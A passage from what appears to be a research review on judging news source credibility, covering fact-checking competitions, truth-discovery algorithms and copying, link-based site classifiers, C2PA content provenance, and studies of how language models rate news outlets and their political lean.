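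The winning system almost never found articles that disputed the headline, which matter most for exposing a false story. Its F1 on them was 0.035. The three systems relied heavily on shared words and on cues such as "hoax" or "allegedly", and they missed disagreement expressed in other ways. People also found the task hard. When five people labelled 200 pairs of headlines and articles, their combined labels reached an F1 of 0.667 on the disputing articles, and their agreement on the three related labels was only 0.218, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

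The FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) competitions test the whole process of fact-checking, from claim to verdict. They began in 2018 with claims people wrote from Wikipedia sentences, and have since moved to claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. AVeriTeC, the collection of text claims, contains 4,568 such claims from 50 organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). A system has to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

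*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the system that won in 2025. The system cuts the web pages collected for a claim into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and retrieves the 40 passages closest to the claim. It then keeps ten that differ from one another, so that one report doesn't fill every place. A language model small enough to run on a single graphics card writes up to ten questions that would settle the claim and answers them from the passages. In the same output, it rates each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5, and the program returns the one with the highest rating.

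The system scored 0.33 on 1,000 new claims, against 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. A correct verdict counts only if the system also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had used, so the scores understate how often its verdicts were right. When Ullrich and Drchal kept the retrieved passages fixed and tried other language models, including the much larger GPT-4o, scores on a separate set of claims stayed between 0.39 and 0.42. This suggests that retrieval limits these systems more than the choice of model does. Judged on verdicts alone, the best system compared in *ClaimCheck* was right on 75.2% of a development set.

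The 2026 competition used claims that combine an image with text. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report a winning score of 0.5455, against 0.1136 for the baseline. The evidence condition matters because about 78% of the test claims were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have given the right verdict on that share of them without looking anything up.

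Stance labelling has improved a lot since 2017 but is still far from perfect. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 3,006 English texts whose writers favoured, opposed or took no position on some target. GPT-5.6 averaged an F1 of 78.1 out of 100 over the three labels and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 74.5. Both ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores. Cheaper specialised systems did about as well. An older open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on examples of the task, reached 79.9. Jev, a commercial model that only picks from a fixed list of options, reached 77.9 for 7 cents, against $3.90 for GPT-5.6.

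In a second test, on Chinese conversations, every model did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a name or a topic. GPT-5.6 fell from 78.0 to 70.7. Checking news mostly involves full claims. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports a higher score, 0.889, for a small classifier on topics absent from its training data. But the classifier was labelling documents that the researchers had planted to push one side of a question, and these probably state their position more plainly than news reports do.

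The simplest way to score a source from its stances is to take the share that match the final verdicts, leaving out articles that only discuss a claim. Labeling mistakes shrink the differences between outlets' scores. Suppose one outlet takes the right side 90% of the time and another 50%, and the program mistakes support for dispute, or the reverse, in 22% of cases. The first outlet's measured score is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22, or about 72%, while the second stays at 50%. The gap falls from 40 points to 22, and collecting more articles does not restore it.

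The score is also circular, because it depends on verdicts, and a sensible verdict should already give more weight to reliable outlets. The winning system of 2025 avoids this problem by leaving reliability out. Its prompt gives the model each page's URL but doesn't ask it how much to trust the page.

### Agreement, and what copying does to it

Truth discovery algorithms simultaneously estimate which claims are true and which sources are accurate, using each estimate to update the other. Suppose three sources answer the same four questions and there is no answer key. The simplest method takes the majority answer to each question as true and then scores each source against those answers.

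| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Score among three sources | Score after two copies of C join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | x | x | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B | x | x | x | y | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| C | y | y | x | y | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Majority of three | x | x | x | y | | |
| Majority after copies | y | y | x | y | | |

With three sources, B looks perfect and C looks poor. If two websites copy C's answers, the majority answer on the first two questions changes from x to y. C now has a perfect score, and A drops from 3/4 to 1/4, although the copies add no new evidence about the questions.

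More careful methods weight each vote by the source's estimated accuracy. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give a standard version. Let A(s) be the accuracy of source s, and let n be the number of possible wrong answers to a question. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. weight of an answer = the product of n × A(s) / (1 − A(s)) over all sources s that give it
2. probability of an answer = its weight ÷ the total weight of all possible answers
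3. A(s) = the average probability of the answers that s gives

An answer that no source gives has weight 1. The rule assumes that each question has one true answer, that sources make mistakes independently, and that they choose each wrong answer equally often.

If n is 5 and every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8, each vote has a weight of 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20. On the first question, x has weight 20 × 20 = 400, y has 20, and the four answers that nobody gave have 1 each, so the probability of x is 400/424, or 0.94. After one round, the accuracies are 0.73 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.51 for C. Further rounds bring them to 3/4, 4/4 and 2/4, the same as in the simple vote.

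With the two copies of C included, the same rule scores C at 0.98 and A at 0.27 after one round. In the second round, each of the three votes from C and its copies is worth about 200, while A's is worth less than 2. Weighting by accuracy therefore makes the error worse, because C and its copies get more weight for having won the first vote.

Copy detection tries to correct this by looking at the mistakes sources share. Accurate sources often give the same true answer, but independent sources rarely give the same false one. With the numbers above, two independent sources give the same false answer to a question with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.008. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 20 times as high. A shared true answer is only 1.2 times as likely under copying. If the algorithm takes x, x, x, y as the truth, C and its copy share two false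 answers and two true ones. That agreement is almost 600 times as likely under copying as under independence.

But if the algorithm has already accepted y, y, x, y, all four shared answers count as true and copying is only about twice as likely as independence. Accepting the copied answers therefore removes most of the evidence of copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) had described this circular problem years earlier, noting that identifying the copiers and identifying the true answers each seem to require doing the other first. *Data Fusion* therefore checks for copying in the first round, before the algorithm has settled on any answers.

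In the example, two independent sources agree on a question with probability 0.648, whether their shared answer is true or false, and a source and its copier agree with probability 0.93. C and each copy agree on all four questions, so the probability of copying is about 81% if the odds were even beforehand. The algorithm then counts C as one full vote, the first copy as 0.35 of a vote and the second as 0.12, which makes 1.48 votes for y. A and B agree on three of the four questions, so the algorithm discounts them slightly too, to a combined 1.70 votes for x. The answer x wins narrowly, and because the shared y answers now seem false, the algorithm discounts the copies more heavily in the next round.

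Dong and colleagues tested the method on data from the book marketplace AbeBooks, where 877 bookstores gave often conflicting author lists for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. Simple voting got 71% of those author lists right. Weighting stores by accuracy alone raised that to 79%, accounting for copying alone gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. The best version, which also treated similar spellings as partial agreement, reached 89%. Voting only among the ten or so stores that others copied most gave 58%, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

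*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method cannot easily detect a site that copies from a good source, since the two share few mistakes, and that it also has trouble when several sites copy from one hidden original or in a chain. Mistaking independent sites for copiers seems more worrying. The first sites to correct a widespread mistake will agree on an answer that most others contradict, and the algorithm may take their agreement for copying and discount them. An algorithm that uses only patterns of agreement cannot tell these sites from a few that copied one unreliable source.

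Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the idea across the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, which scored sites by the correctness of the facts they state. Sixteen extraction programs had pulled 2.8 billion three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than 2 billion pages. The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so a naive method would have lowered the scores of accurate sites because of extraction errors.

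Their model therefore estimates separately whether a page really states a fact and whether the fact is true. In one illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, an apparent tie. After the model learns which programs to discount, the probability of "USA" is 0.995. A site's score is then

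accuracy = Σ (probability that the site states the fact × probability that the fact is true) ÷ Σ (probability that the site states the fact),

where each sum runs over all the facts that the programs extracted from the site.

The method scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Dong and colleagues drew 100 sites at random from those scoring above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of the 85 had a score above 0.5 on PageRank, a measure of how well other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy. No panel of raters could cover millions of obscure sites, and the scores did not depend on raters' opinions. The method still relied on people in another way, because it worked much better with starting values from Freebase, an existing database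 of facts.

The 85% figure covers only sites with high scores, so it doesn't show how many good sites the method marked down. Some sites earned high scores with trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that repeatedly stated that the films were in Hindi. The extraction programs could handle only simple facts, and collected facts like birthplaces most easily, so a health site could score well for giving doctors' birthplaces correctly even if it was wrong about vaccines. Dong and colleagues also left out copy detection, which nobody had yet made work for billions of pages, so the web-scale version was open to the failure in the example. AI search agents that count how many pages agree can make the same mistake.

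### Links as evidence

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, treats a link like an academic citation. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) traces the idea to citation analysis, which ranks research by how often other researchers cite it. A plain count of links would be easy to inflate, so in PageRank the weight of a link also depends on the page it comes from. Every page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and the calculation repeats until the scores stop changing. A page with a score of 6 and three links passes 2 to each, so one link from an important page with few links can outweigh hundreds from obscure ones.

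The gossip sites show that link-based scoring measures prominence, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Anyone can also manipulate it by setting up sites that link to each other. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes an early defence called TrustRank, which starts the calculation from a chosen set of good sites and passes scores outward through links, so a closed ring of spam sites scores very low.

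More recent classifiers are trained on the links around sites that people have already rated. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, used 3,211 news sites, most of them labelled by Media Bias/Fact Check. For each site, they collected 24 figures from a company that sells link data to marketers, such as the number of links from universities, along with the ten sites that linked to it most and the ten it linked to most. Their graph neural network, a model that describes each site partly through the sites connected to it, identified unreliable sites with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best model that used only a site's own figures. Accuracy hardly changed (84% against 83.5%), so using the neighbouring sites mainly improved detection of unreliable ones. A simpler model reached 0.96 on an older set of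 137 sites, but the larger set is a better guide to what the method can do.

A site's outgoing links were more informative than its incoming ones. Carragher and colleagues suggest this is because a site chooses which sites it links to but has less control over which sites link to it. They also used links to find unreliable sites that were not on any list. They looked for sites that linked heavily to several known unreliable ones, then checked where else those sites linked. In a sample of 200 candidates, 42% were not news sites, but 83% of the news sites were of mixed reliability or worse.

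In *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024), Williams, Carragher and Carley added Twitter users to the web graph, reasoning that someone who shares one unreliable site is likely to share others. They used 11,327 sites from Lin and colleagues' merged list of professional ratings and counted the bottom two fifths as unreliable. Their model's accuracy averaged 78.7% over ten runs, compared with about 60% for calling every site reliable. On the held-out sites that GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had also rated, their model was right 81.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 78.2%.

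That lead is small, amounting to about 27 sites if a tenth of the 7,317 sites that both had rated fell into the held-out part. The graph model had also trained on some 9,000 labelled sites from the same list, whereas GPT-3.5 was given only a web address and no examples to learn from. Yang and Menczer, who did the original GPT-3.5 ratings, could not repeat the comparison for their later audit because the code and data were unavailable. The result shows that links and sharing habits contain about as much information about a site's rating as an early chatbot had absorbed from its training text, but it doesn't indicate how current models would do.

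The link graph can reveal connections that reading the sites would not. Of the 25 unlabelled sites that the model rated most confidently as unreliable, six sold dubious medical products, used the same page template, ran from the same internet address and linked to one another. All six also linked to a site with advice on how to "detox" from vaccines. The model did not use the sites' text. But one variant also used the odd search phrases for which unreliable sites rank highly on Google. The ten sites it rated most confidently as unreliable included seven social media platforms, Amazon and iTunes, because those also come up in searches for pseudoscience.

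The same approach works on private messaging. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) used data from 24,658 Telegram chats to link news sites that users posted in the same chats more often than chance would predict. Reliable sites tended to appear alongside other reliable ones. A model that read the sites' articles sorted them into reliable, questionable and unreliable with 55% accuracy, compared with 36% for random guessing. Adding the network raised accuracy to 63%. Without the articles, the network raised it from 47% to 53%. The best model still missed 70 of 171 unreliable sites, which is too many to rely on it without a human check.

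All of these classifiers learned from professional ratings, so any slant in the ratings can carry over to new sites. When Carragher and colleagues looked for new bad sites, about 80% of their sample was American, and most of the sites with a political leaning were on the far right, much like the list they started from. The method also works poorly for new sites because it needs a long history of links, so an honest new site has no record to help it. Carragher and colleagues dropped every site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, which removed more than 500 sites that were still running. Owners of dishonest sites can also escape a bad record by changing names. In 2019 the founders of YourNewsWire, which many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, renamed it NewsPunch. Carragher and colleagues found that more than half the sites on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to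 2019 were dead.

### What a signed file proves

Links and agreement provide evidence about a publisher's record. Provenance signals describe where a particular file came from and how someone edited it, and are often secured by a digital signature. They have become more useful as files have become harder to judge by how they read or look. Readers in Loth and colleagues' experiment could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, and image generators make fakes that look like photographs.

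The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which grew out of projects led by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. It adds a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. It then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

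To check a file, software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, verifies the signature, and confirms that the certificate is one it accepts. If someone has altered the statements, the signature no longer matches. Older kinds of photo metadata, such as the date and camera settings that most phones store, have no such protection, and anyone can edit them with free software.

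A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain key made these statements and that nobody has changed them since. A forger who copies the BBC's website still cannot sign a video as the BBC without stealing its key. The signature is better evidence that a clip comes from the organisation named on it than any inspection of the clip itself.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that the hash does not cover the whole file. The specification allows an "exclusion range", which may include metadata from other standards, and software can change the data inside it without invalidating the signature. The critique also says that promotional material and public statements by supporters have sometimes overstated what the system delivers, which could lead policymakers and the public to rely on it too much.

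A signature does not show that the content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that trust in signed content depends on trust in the signer. A signed photograph can show a staged scene, and a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. A propaganda outlet can sign its videos as easily as a news agency can. Provenance identifies the source to judge, but the reader still has to judge it by other means, such as looking up the signer's record.

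A file's lack of signed credentials is stronger evidence against it when most honest files have them. As of October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Adobe's creative software adds credentials, image generators attach them to their output, and browsers and platforms are beginning to check them. The first consumer camera to add them, a Leica, came out in October 2023. But the same source says that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip the credentials. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) adds that users can delete them on purpose and that open-source image generators, which people run on their own computers, may never add them.

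Suppose that half of the pictures a person doubts are genuine, that 5% of the genuine ones still have valid credentials when they arrive, and that none of the fakes do. If a picture has no credentials, the chance that it is genuine falls only from 50% to about 49%. If 95% of genuine pictures kept their credentials, it would fall to about 5%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly argues that checkers would have to treat missing credentials as suspicious to discourage people from removing them, which makes sense only if nearly all content carries them. It would also require sites everywhere to preserve the records. Until then, distrusting every picture without credentials would mean rejecting nearly all genuine ones, including most of what ordinary witnesses film on their phones and post online.

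## Tests of language models against professional news ratings

A classifier that scores sites from their links has to learn from thousands of sites that people have already rated. A language model can rate an outlet without such examples because its training text includes a lot of writing about news outlets. Several research groups have compared language models' ratings with those of professionals. Most treated ratings from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check or a list built from such ratings as correct, so their results measure how closely a model agrees with professionals and can't show whether it judges better than they do.

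### Rating an outlet from its web address

Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the address of a news site, such as reuters.com, and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. They tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini), three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 7,523 sites came from Lin and colleagues' merged list of professional ratings, excluding sites missing from a ranking of 5.5 million active websites.

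On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation between a model and the professional list was 0.50. For comparison, the professional lists that Lin and colleagues merged correlated with each other at between 0.32 and 0.90. The models agreed much more closely with one another than with the professional list, with an average correlation of 0.79, even though three different companies had built them. Yang and Menczer suspect that the companies used overlapping training data and that the models summarise the same descriptions of each outlet.

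This close agreement limits what anyone can gain by consulting several models. Averaging helps only as far as the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that each of k judges correlates with the answer key at v, and that any two judges correlate with each other at r. Their average then correlates with the key at

v × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

With v = 0.50 and r = 0.79, nine models together correlate with the key at about 0.55, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 0.56. If the models had correlated with each other at only 0.30, nine of them would have reached 0.81. The calculation is approximate because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. It also counts every disagreement with the key as the models' error, though some may be the professionals' mistakes.

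Within each company's family, the larger models declined to rate more of the sites, mostly obscure ones, while the smaller models answered more often and made more errors. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and counted it as a clear mistake when a model linked a site to the wrong organisation or rated a site it had failed to identify. Five of the nine models took aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. Anyone who opened the page would see the difference. When the models did give a rating, it matched the professionals' about as well for unpopular sites as for popular ones, so a model's refusal to answer seems to be useful information.

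More capable models did not do better on this test. Ratings from GPT-3.5, an older model that Yang and Menczer tested separately, also had a correlation of 0.50 with the professionals' ratings. o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, made more clear mistakes than any other OpenAI model in the audit. Yang and Menczer conclude that future models might not rate sources better just because they are more capable in general. That seems reasonable when a model is given only a site's address, since it can't work out by reasoning who runs a site it has never read about. The conclusion is weaker for a model that can open the page or search the web.

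### Rating an outlet from its home page

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave the models more information by including the text of each outlet's home page. They started from 7,715 English-language news sites that NewsGuard had rated, but many were dead or blocked the download, which left 2,286. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Six models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick) then classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable, with no definition of either word.

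The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the reliable outlets and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, considerably more than the other four models. This is a skepticism bias, the same kind of error that Pfänder and Altay found in people judging headlines. Loru and colleagues suggest that a home page may not show some of the things NewsGuard gives points for, such as a policy on corrections.

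They also compared the verdicts with Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility levels for 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with more than 90% of the "High" and "Low" ratings. But GPT-4o mini called 75% of the "Medium" sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. The models had to choose between two labels, and neither is correct for a "Medium" site, so these verdicts are not clear errors. Some "Medium" sites may also be accurate outlets that are merely small and partisan.

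### Fifty people and one agent

Loru and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which people and a language model judged the same outlets by the same procedure. In a laboratory at Sapienza University of Rome, they tested 50 Italian adults who had no training in judging sources and were 28 years old on average. Each participant chose five of six criteria (factual accuracy, transparency about ownership, named authors, diverse perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing) and ranked them by importance. Participants then read up to two articles on each of six Italian news sites, scored each site on their chosen criteria, and said whether it was reliable. Each session took 15 to 20 minutes.

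The machine was a chain of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model. One agent chose and ranked the criteria, and two others fetched the home page and up to two articles. Five more each scored the site on one criterion, and a final agent read their reports and gave the verdict. The participants judged 37 sites between them, but some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers 27. (The preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives 31, and that number still circulates.)

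The people's verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's, since the people were about as likely to call an unreliable site reliable as a reliable one. The agents did better, identifying every unreliable site, but they struggled with the reliable ones. Their success with unreliable sites is less impressive than it sounds, because any judge that rejects most sites will catch nearly all the unreliable ones. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the people had called reliable and mostly agreed with the people about the rest, so they must have rejected most of the 27 sites. But they accepted only sites that NewsGuard also rates reliable, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

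Both the agents and people nearly always put factual accuracy first. The agents also usually ranked transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, but people rarely chose it and gave more weight to tone and writing. This matches Wineburg and McGrew's finding that fact-checkers ask who is behind a site while students look at its presentation.

The experiment was small, with only one model and about eight judgments per site, and its rules favored the model. Participants had to stay on the site they were judging, so unlike the fact-checkers, they could not look up its owner elsewhere. The agents could not search the wider web either, but they had the site's address, and Gemini's training text probably included what other people had written about many of these outlets. For outside information, participants had only what they remembered. The result shows that an inexpensive model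 can outperform untrained readers who are not allowed to look anything up. Nobody has run the same test with readers who can search, or with professional fact-checkers.

### Political lean

Yang and Menczer measured the models' political lean on 2,683 American sites, each scored by how often Democrats and Republicans on Twitter shared links to it. They subtracted the professional rating from the model's rating for each site and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Without the subtraction, a model that simply agreed with the professionals would appear to favour left-leaning sites, because those sites had higher professional ratings on average. After the subtraction, seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites. GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini showed no significant lean.

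Yang and Menczer then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites in the Republican role, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites in the Democratic role. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant lean, and all nine agreed with the professionals more closely than they did with no role. Averaging a model's ratings across the roles worked about as well as using the Independent role alone. One sentence in a prompt can therefore change which outlets a model rates as trustworthy, and a chatbot that adapts to its users' politics could give people with different politics opposite advice about the same newspaper.

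Loru and colleagues found a similar pattern with home pages. They repeatedly drew random samples of 40 sites from each combination of political lean and NewsGuard verdict, so every group counted equally. The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centre or left-leaning ones, and tended to overestimate the reliability of centre and left-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words, because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text. They do not think the models have political preferences.

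A judge can make this kind of error without disliking conservatives. If 70% of the left-leaning sites on a list are reliable but only 30% of the right-leaning ones are, a judge who knows only a site's politics will be right most often by accepting every left-leaning site and rejecting every right-leaning one. This is still unfair to the reliable right-leaning sites. Guessing by group cannot fully explain Yang and Menczer's result, however, because a judge who gave every site its group's average rating would rate some sites too high and others too low, and the errors within each group would cancel out.

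Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) offer another explanation in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*: the models seem to lean left because professional raters agree more with left-leaning readers. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 27 American and 20 German outlets, and compared the ratings with Media Bias/Fact Check's marks for factual reporting and with opinion surveys. They asked each question in English and German, in two wordings, ten times each. The table gives the rank correlation between each group's ratings and Media Bias/Fact Check's.

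| Raters | 27 American outlets | 20 German outlets |
|---|---|---|
| The three language models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| All survey respondents together | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| The closest group of respondents | 0.77 (Independents) | 0.86 (people who agree with mainstream media) |
| The most distant group of respondents | −0.47 (Republicans) | −0.08 (people who reject mainstream media) |

In the United States, the models' own ratings were somewhat closer to Democrats' (0.36 to 0.44) than to Republicans' (−0.24 to −0.01), which fits the explanation that their apparent lean comes from agreeing with professionals. But that explanation cannot account for Yang and Menczer's result, because they had already subtracted the professional ratings. Agreement with professionals probably explains some of the apparent lean, but not all of it.

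The table also suggests that the models match professionals better than the public does, even when the public's answers are averaged. However, the comparison favours the models, because Neves and colleagues asked them to rate factual reporting on Media Bias/Fact Check's own scale, whereas the surveys asked people about trust or quality. The models may also have memorised the professional ratings, which would let them do very well here without being able to judge outlets. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04%, though mentioning a rating organisation doesn't prove that a model has memorised its scores. The correlations are higher than Yang and Menczer's partly because the outlets are few and mostly well known.

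Models' ratings can differ from experts' even for outlets that are well known in their own country. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) tested nine models on the 20 most popular outlets in Bangladesh. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other but at only 0.45 with those of local journalism experts, close to the figures for the 7,523 sites. With 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 is only just distinguishable from zero. Six of the models gave higher ratings to outlets that favoured the Awami League, a left-leaning party.

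All these models are old by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI's models in Yang and Menczer's audit date from April to September 2024, and the newest models in the other tests of outlet ratings, such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS, came out in 2025. Newer models' training data probably covers more obscure sites, and they often search before they answer, so the early figures for refusals and mistaken identity are probably out of date. The political lean may have changed too. Several models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, labeled the politics of 12,000 articles in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), and only the older Llama 3.1 showed a left-wing bias. That is a hopeful sign, but a model could label articles evenly and still rate one side's outlets as more trustworthy.

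### Do the models evaluate outlets or remember them?

Loru and colleagues argue that agreement with professionals can be misleading because the models may judge outlets in a different way. They repeated the test, giving the models only each outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 with the home page to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models had apparently learned enough about these outlets in training to rate most of them from the address alone. Loru and colleagues say only that this is "consistent with" recall. A popular article in Scientific American goes much further, saying that language models cannot carry out the steps a person uses to check a claim.

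The address test shows that memory is enough to get most verdicts right, although calling every site in this set reliable would already give an F1 of 0.68 for reliable outlets. The test does not show that a model ignores the page when it has one, and Gemini improved by eight points with the page. A reader who knows the New York Times would also rate it about the same before and after looking at today's home page.

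Loru and colleagues also asked each model to list words that justified its verdict and words from the page that had led to it. For reliable outlets, the models gave terms about transparency and neutral reporting, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often mentioned "local news". For unreliable ones, they gave words such as "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of American presidents. Loru and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about context.

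These lists are useful for finding suspicious patterns. A model that often cites a president's name as a reason for distrust may be penalising outlets for covering politics. But the lists cannot show how the model reached its rating. A careful human rater would also write "transparency" next to good outlets and "conspiracy" next to bad ones. The prompt also asked for the rating before the keywords, and a language model writes its answer in order, so the keywords could not have influenced the rating. They are an explanation after the fact and may be inaccurate.

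A better method is to change the outlet a story is attributed to and see whether the verdict changes. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different named outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. A judge who considered only the text would have no reason to prefer one outlet. Most of the larger models had strong preferences, and these were similar across models. In a second test with real articles from AllSides, the models' choices depended more on the outlet than on the content. Telling the models to disregard the source made little difference.

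When two stories are equally good, preferring the one from the more reliable outlet is sensible. Khan and colleagues also found that the models' preferences depended on more than how famous a source was. In a parallel test with research papers, the models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. That is sensible too, since trustworthiness depends on the subject. The models were much worse at recognising the same source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name and 53% when it saw only the account name, @apfactcheck.

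In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, screenshots of news articles that were identical except for the outlet's name at the top. They asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No". The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was almost certain to say yes when the name was the New York Times and almost certain to say no when it was the National Enquirer. Its ranking of the eight outlets closely followed Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (a correlation of 0.88), although eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate. A logo without any readable name had a similar but weaker effect.

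Liao and Cao then varied the writing too. Every article had one version that named its sources and cited public records, and another that gave the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The table gives the approximate chance of the model answering "Yes", calculated from their averages.

| | Well-sourced version | Badly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Four highly rated outlets | 99% | 83% |
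| Four poorly rated outlets | 27% | 1% |

The outlet affected the model's credibility judgments about 1.8 times as much as the writing did. When the model was asked separately whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended almost entirely on the writing. So the model could tell good sourcing from bad, but gave it less weight than the outlet's name when judging credibility. The outlet outweighed the writing in five of the seven models that Liao and Cao tested, while an author's name did not outweigh it in any.

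Liao and Cao used activation patching to find where in the model the outlet's name affects the verdict. A model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the outlet's name, copied the numbers at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the verdict changed. Copying from the early layers had almost no effect. From layer 19 of 28 onwards, copying began to shift the verdict toward that of the first run. The researchers repeated this with two versions of the writing, and its effect passed through the same layers about as efficiently. The model seems to combine the two kinds of evidence in the same layers, with the name contributing more.

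Finally, they found a pattern in those numbers that corresponded to credibility and weakened it while the model read articles from highly rated outlets. This reduced the gap between the outlets by 41%, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the writing. It also shifted the verdicts on seven outlets that were not used to find the pattern. This kind of experiment can show that something inside the model contributes to a verdict, while a list of keywords can only show what the model writes about the verdict.

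Liao and Cao describe the result as the model trusting the name over the evidence, but they asked the model about the news source. A reader who sees one badly sourced article in the New York Times should still say that the newspaper is generally credible, so a strong effect of the name is partly correct. The model favored the name under all five wordings that Liao and Cao tried, though by varying amounts. They accept that most of this preference is justified but point to specific errors, such as rating the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror when Media Bias/Fact Check has them the other way round. They also report that telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%. Khan and colleagues found that such instructions barely worked, possibly because they used different tasks and models.

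### What models can do without the name

A model that only remembered outlets' reputations would fail if it didn't know which outlet it was judging. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested this on 300 sites and 25,141 articles. Llama 3.3 70B received the text of each article without the site's name, compared it with evidence from a Google search, and labelled the article factual, mixed or misleading. Articles from a site's latest year had a weight of 1, those from the year before 1/2, and those from the year before that 1/3. A simple classifier, trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, then used the weighted share of articles with each label to assign the site one of five levels of factual reporting.

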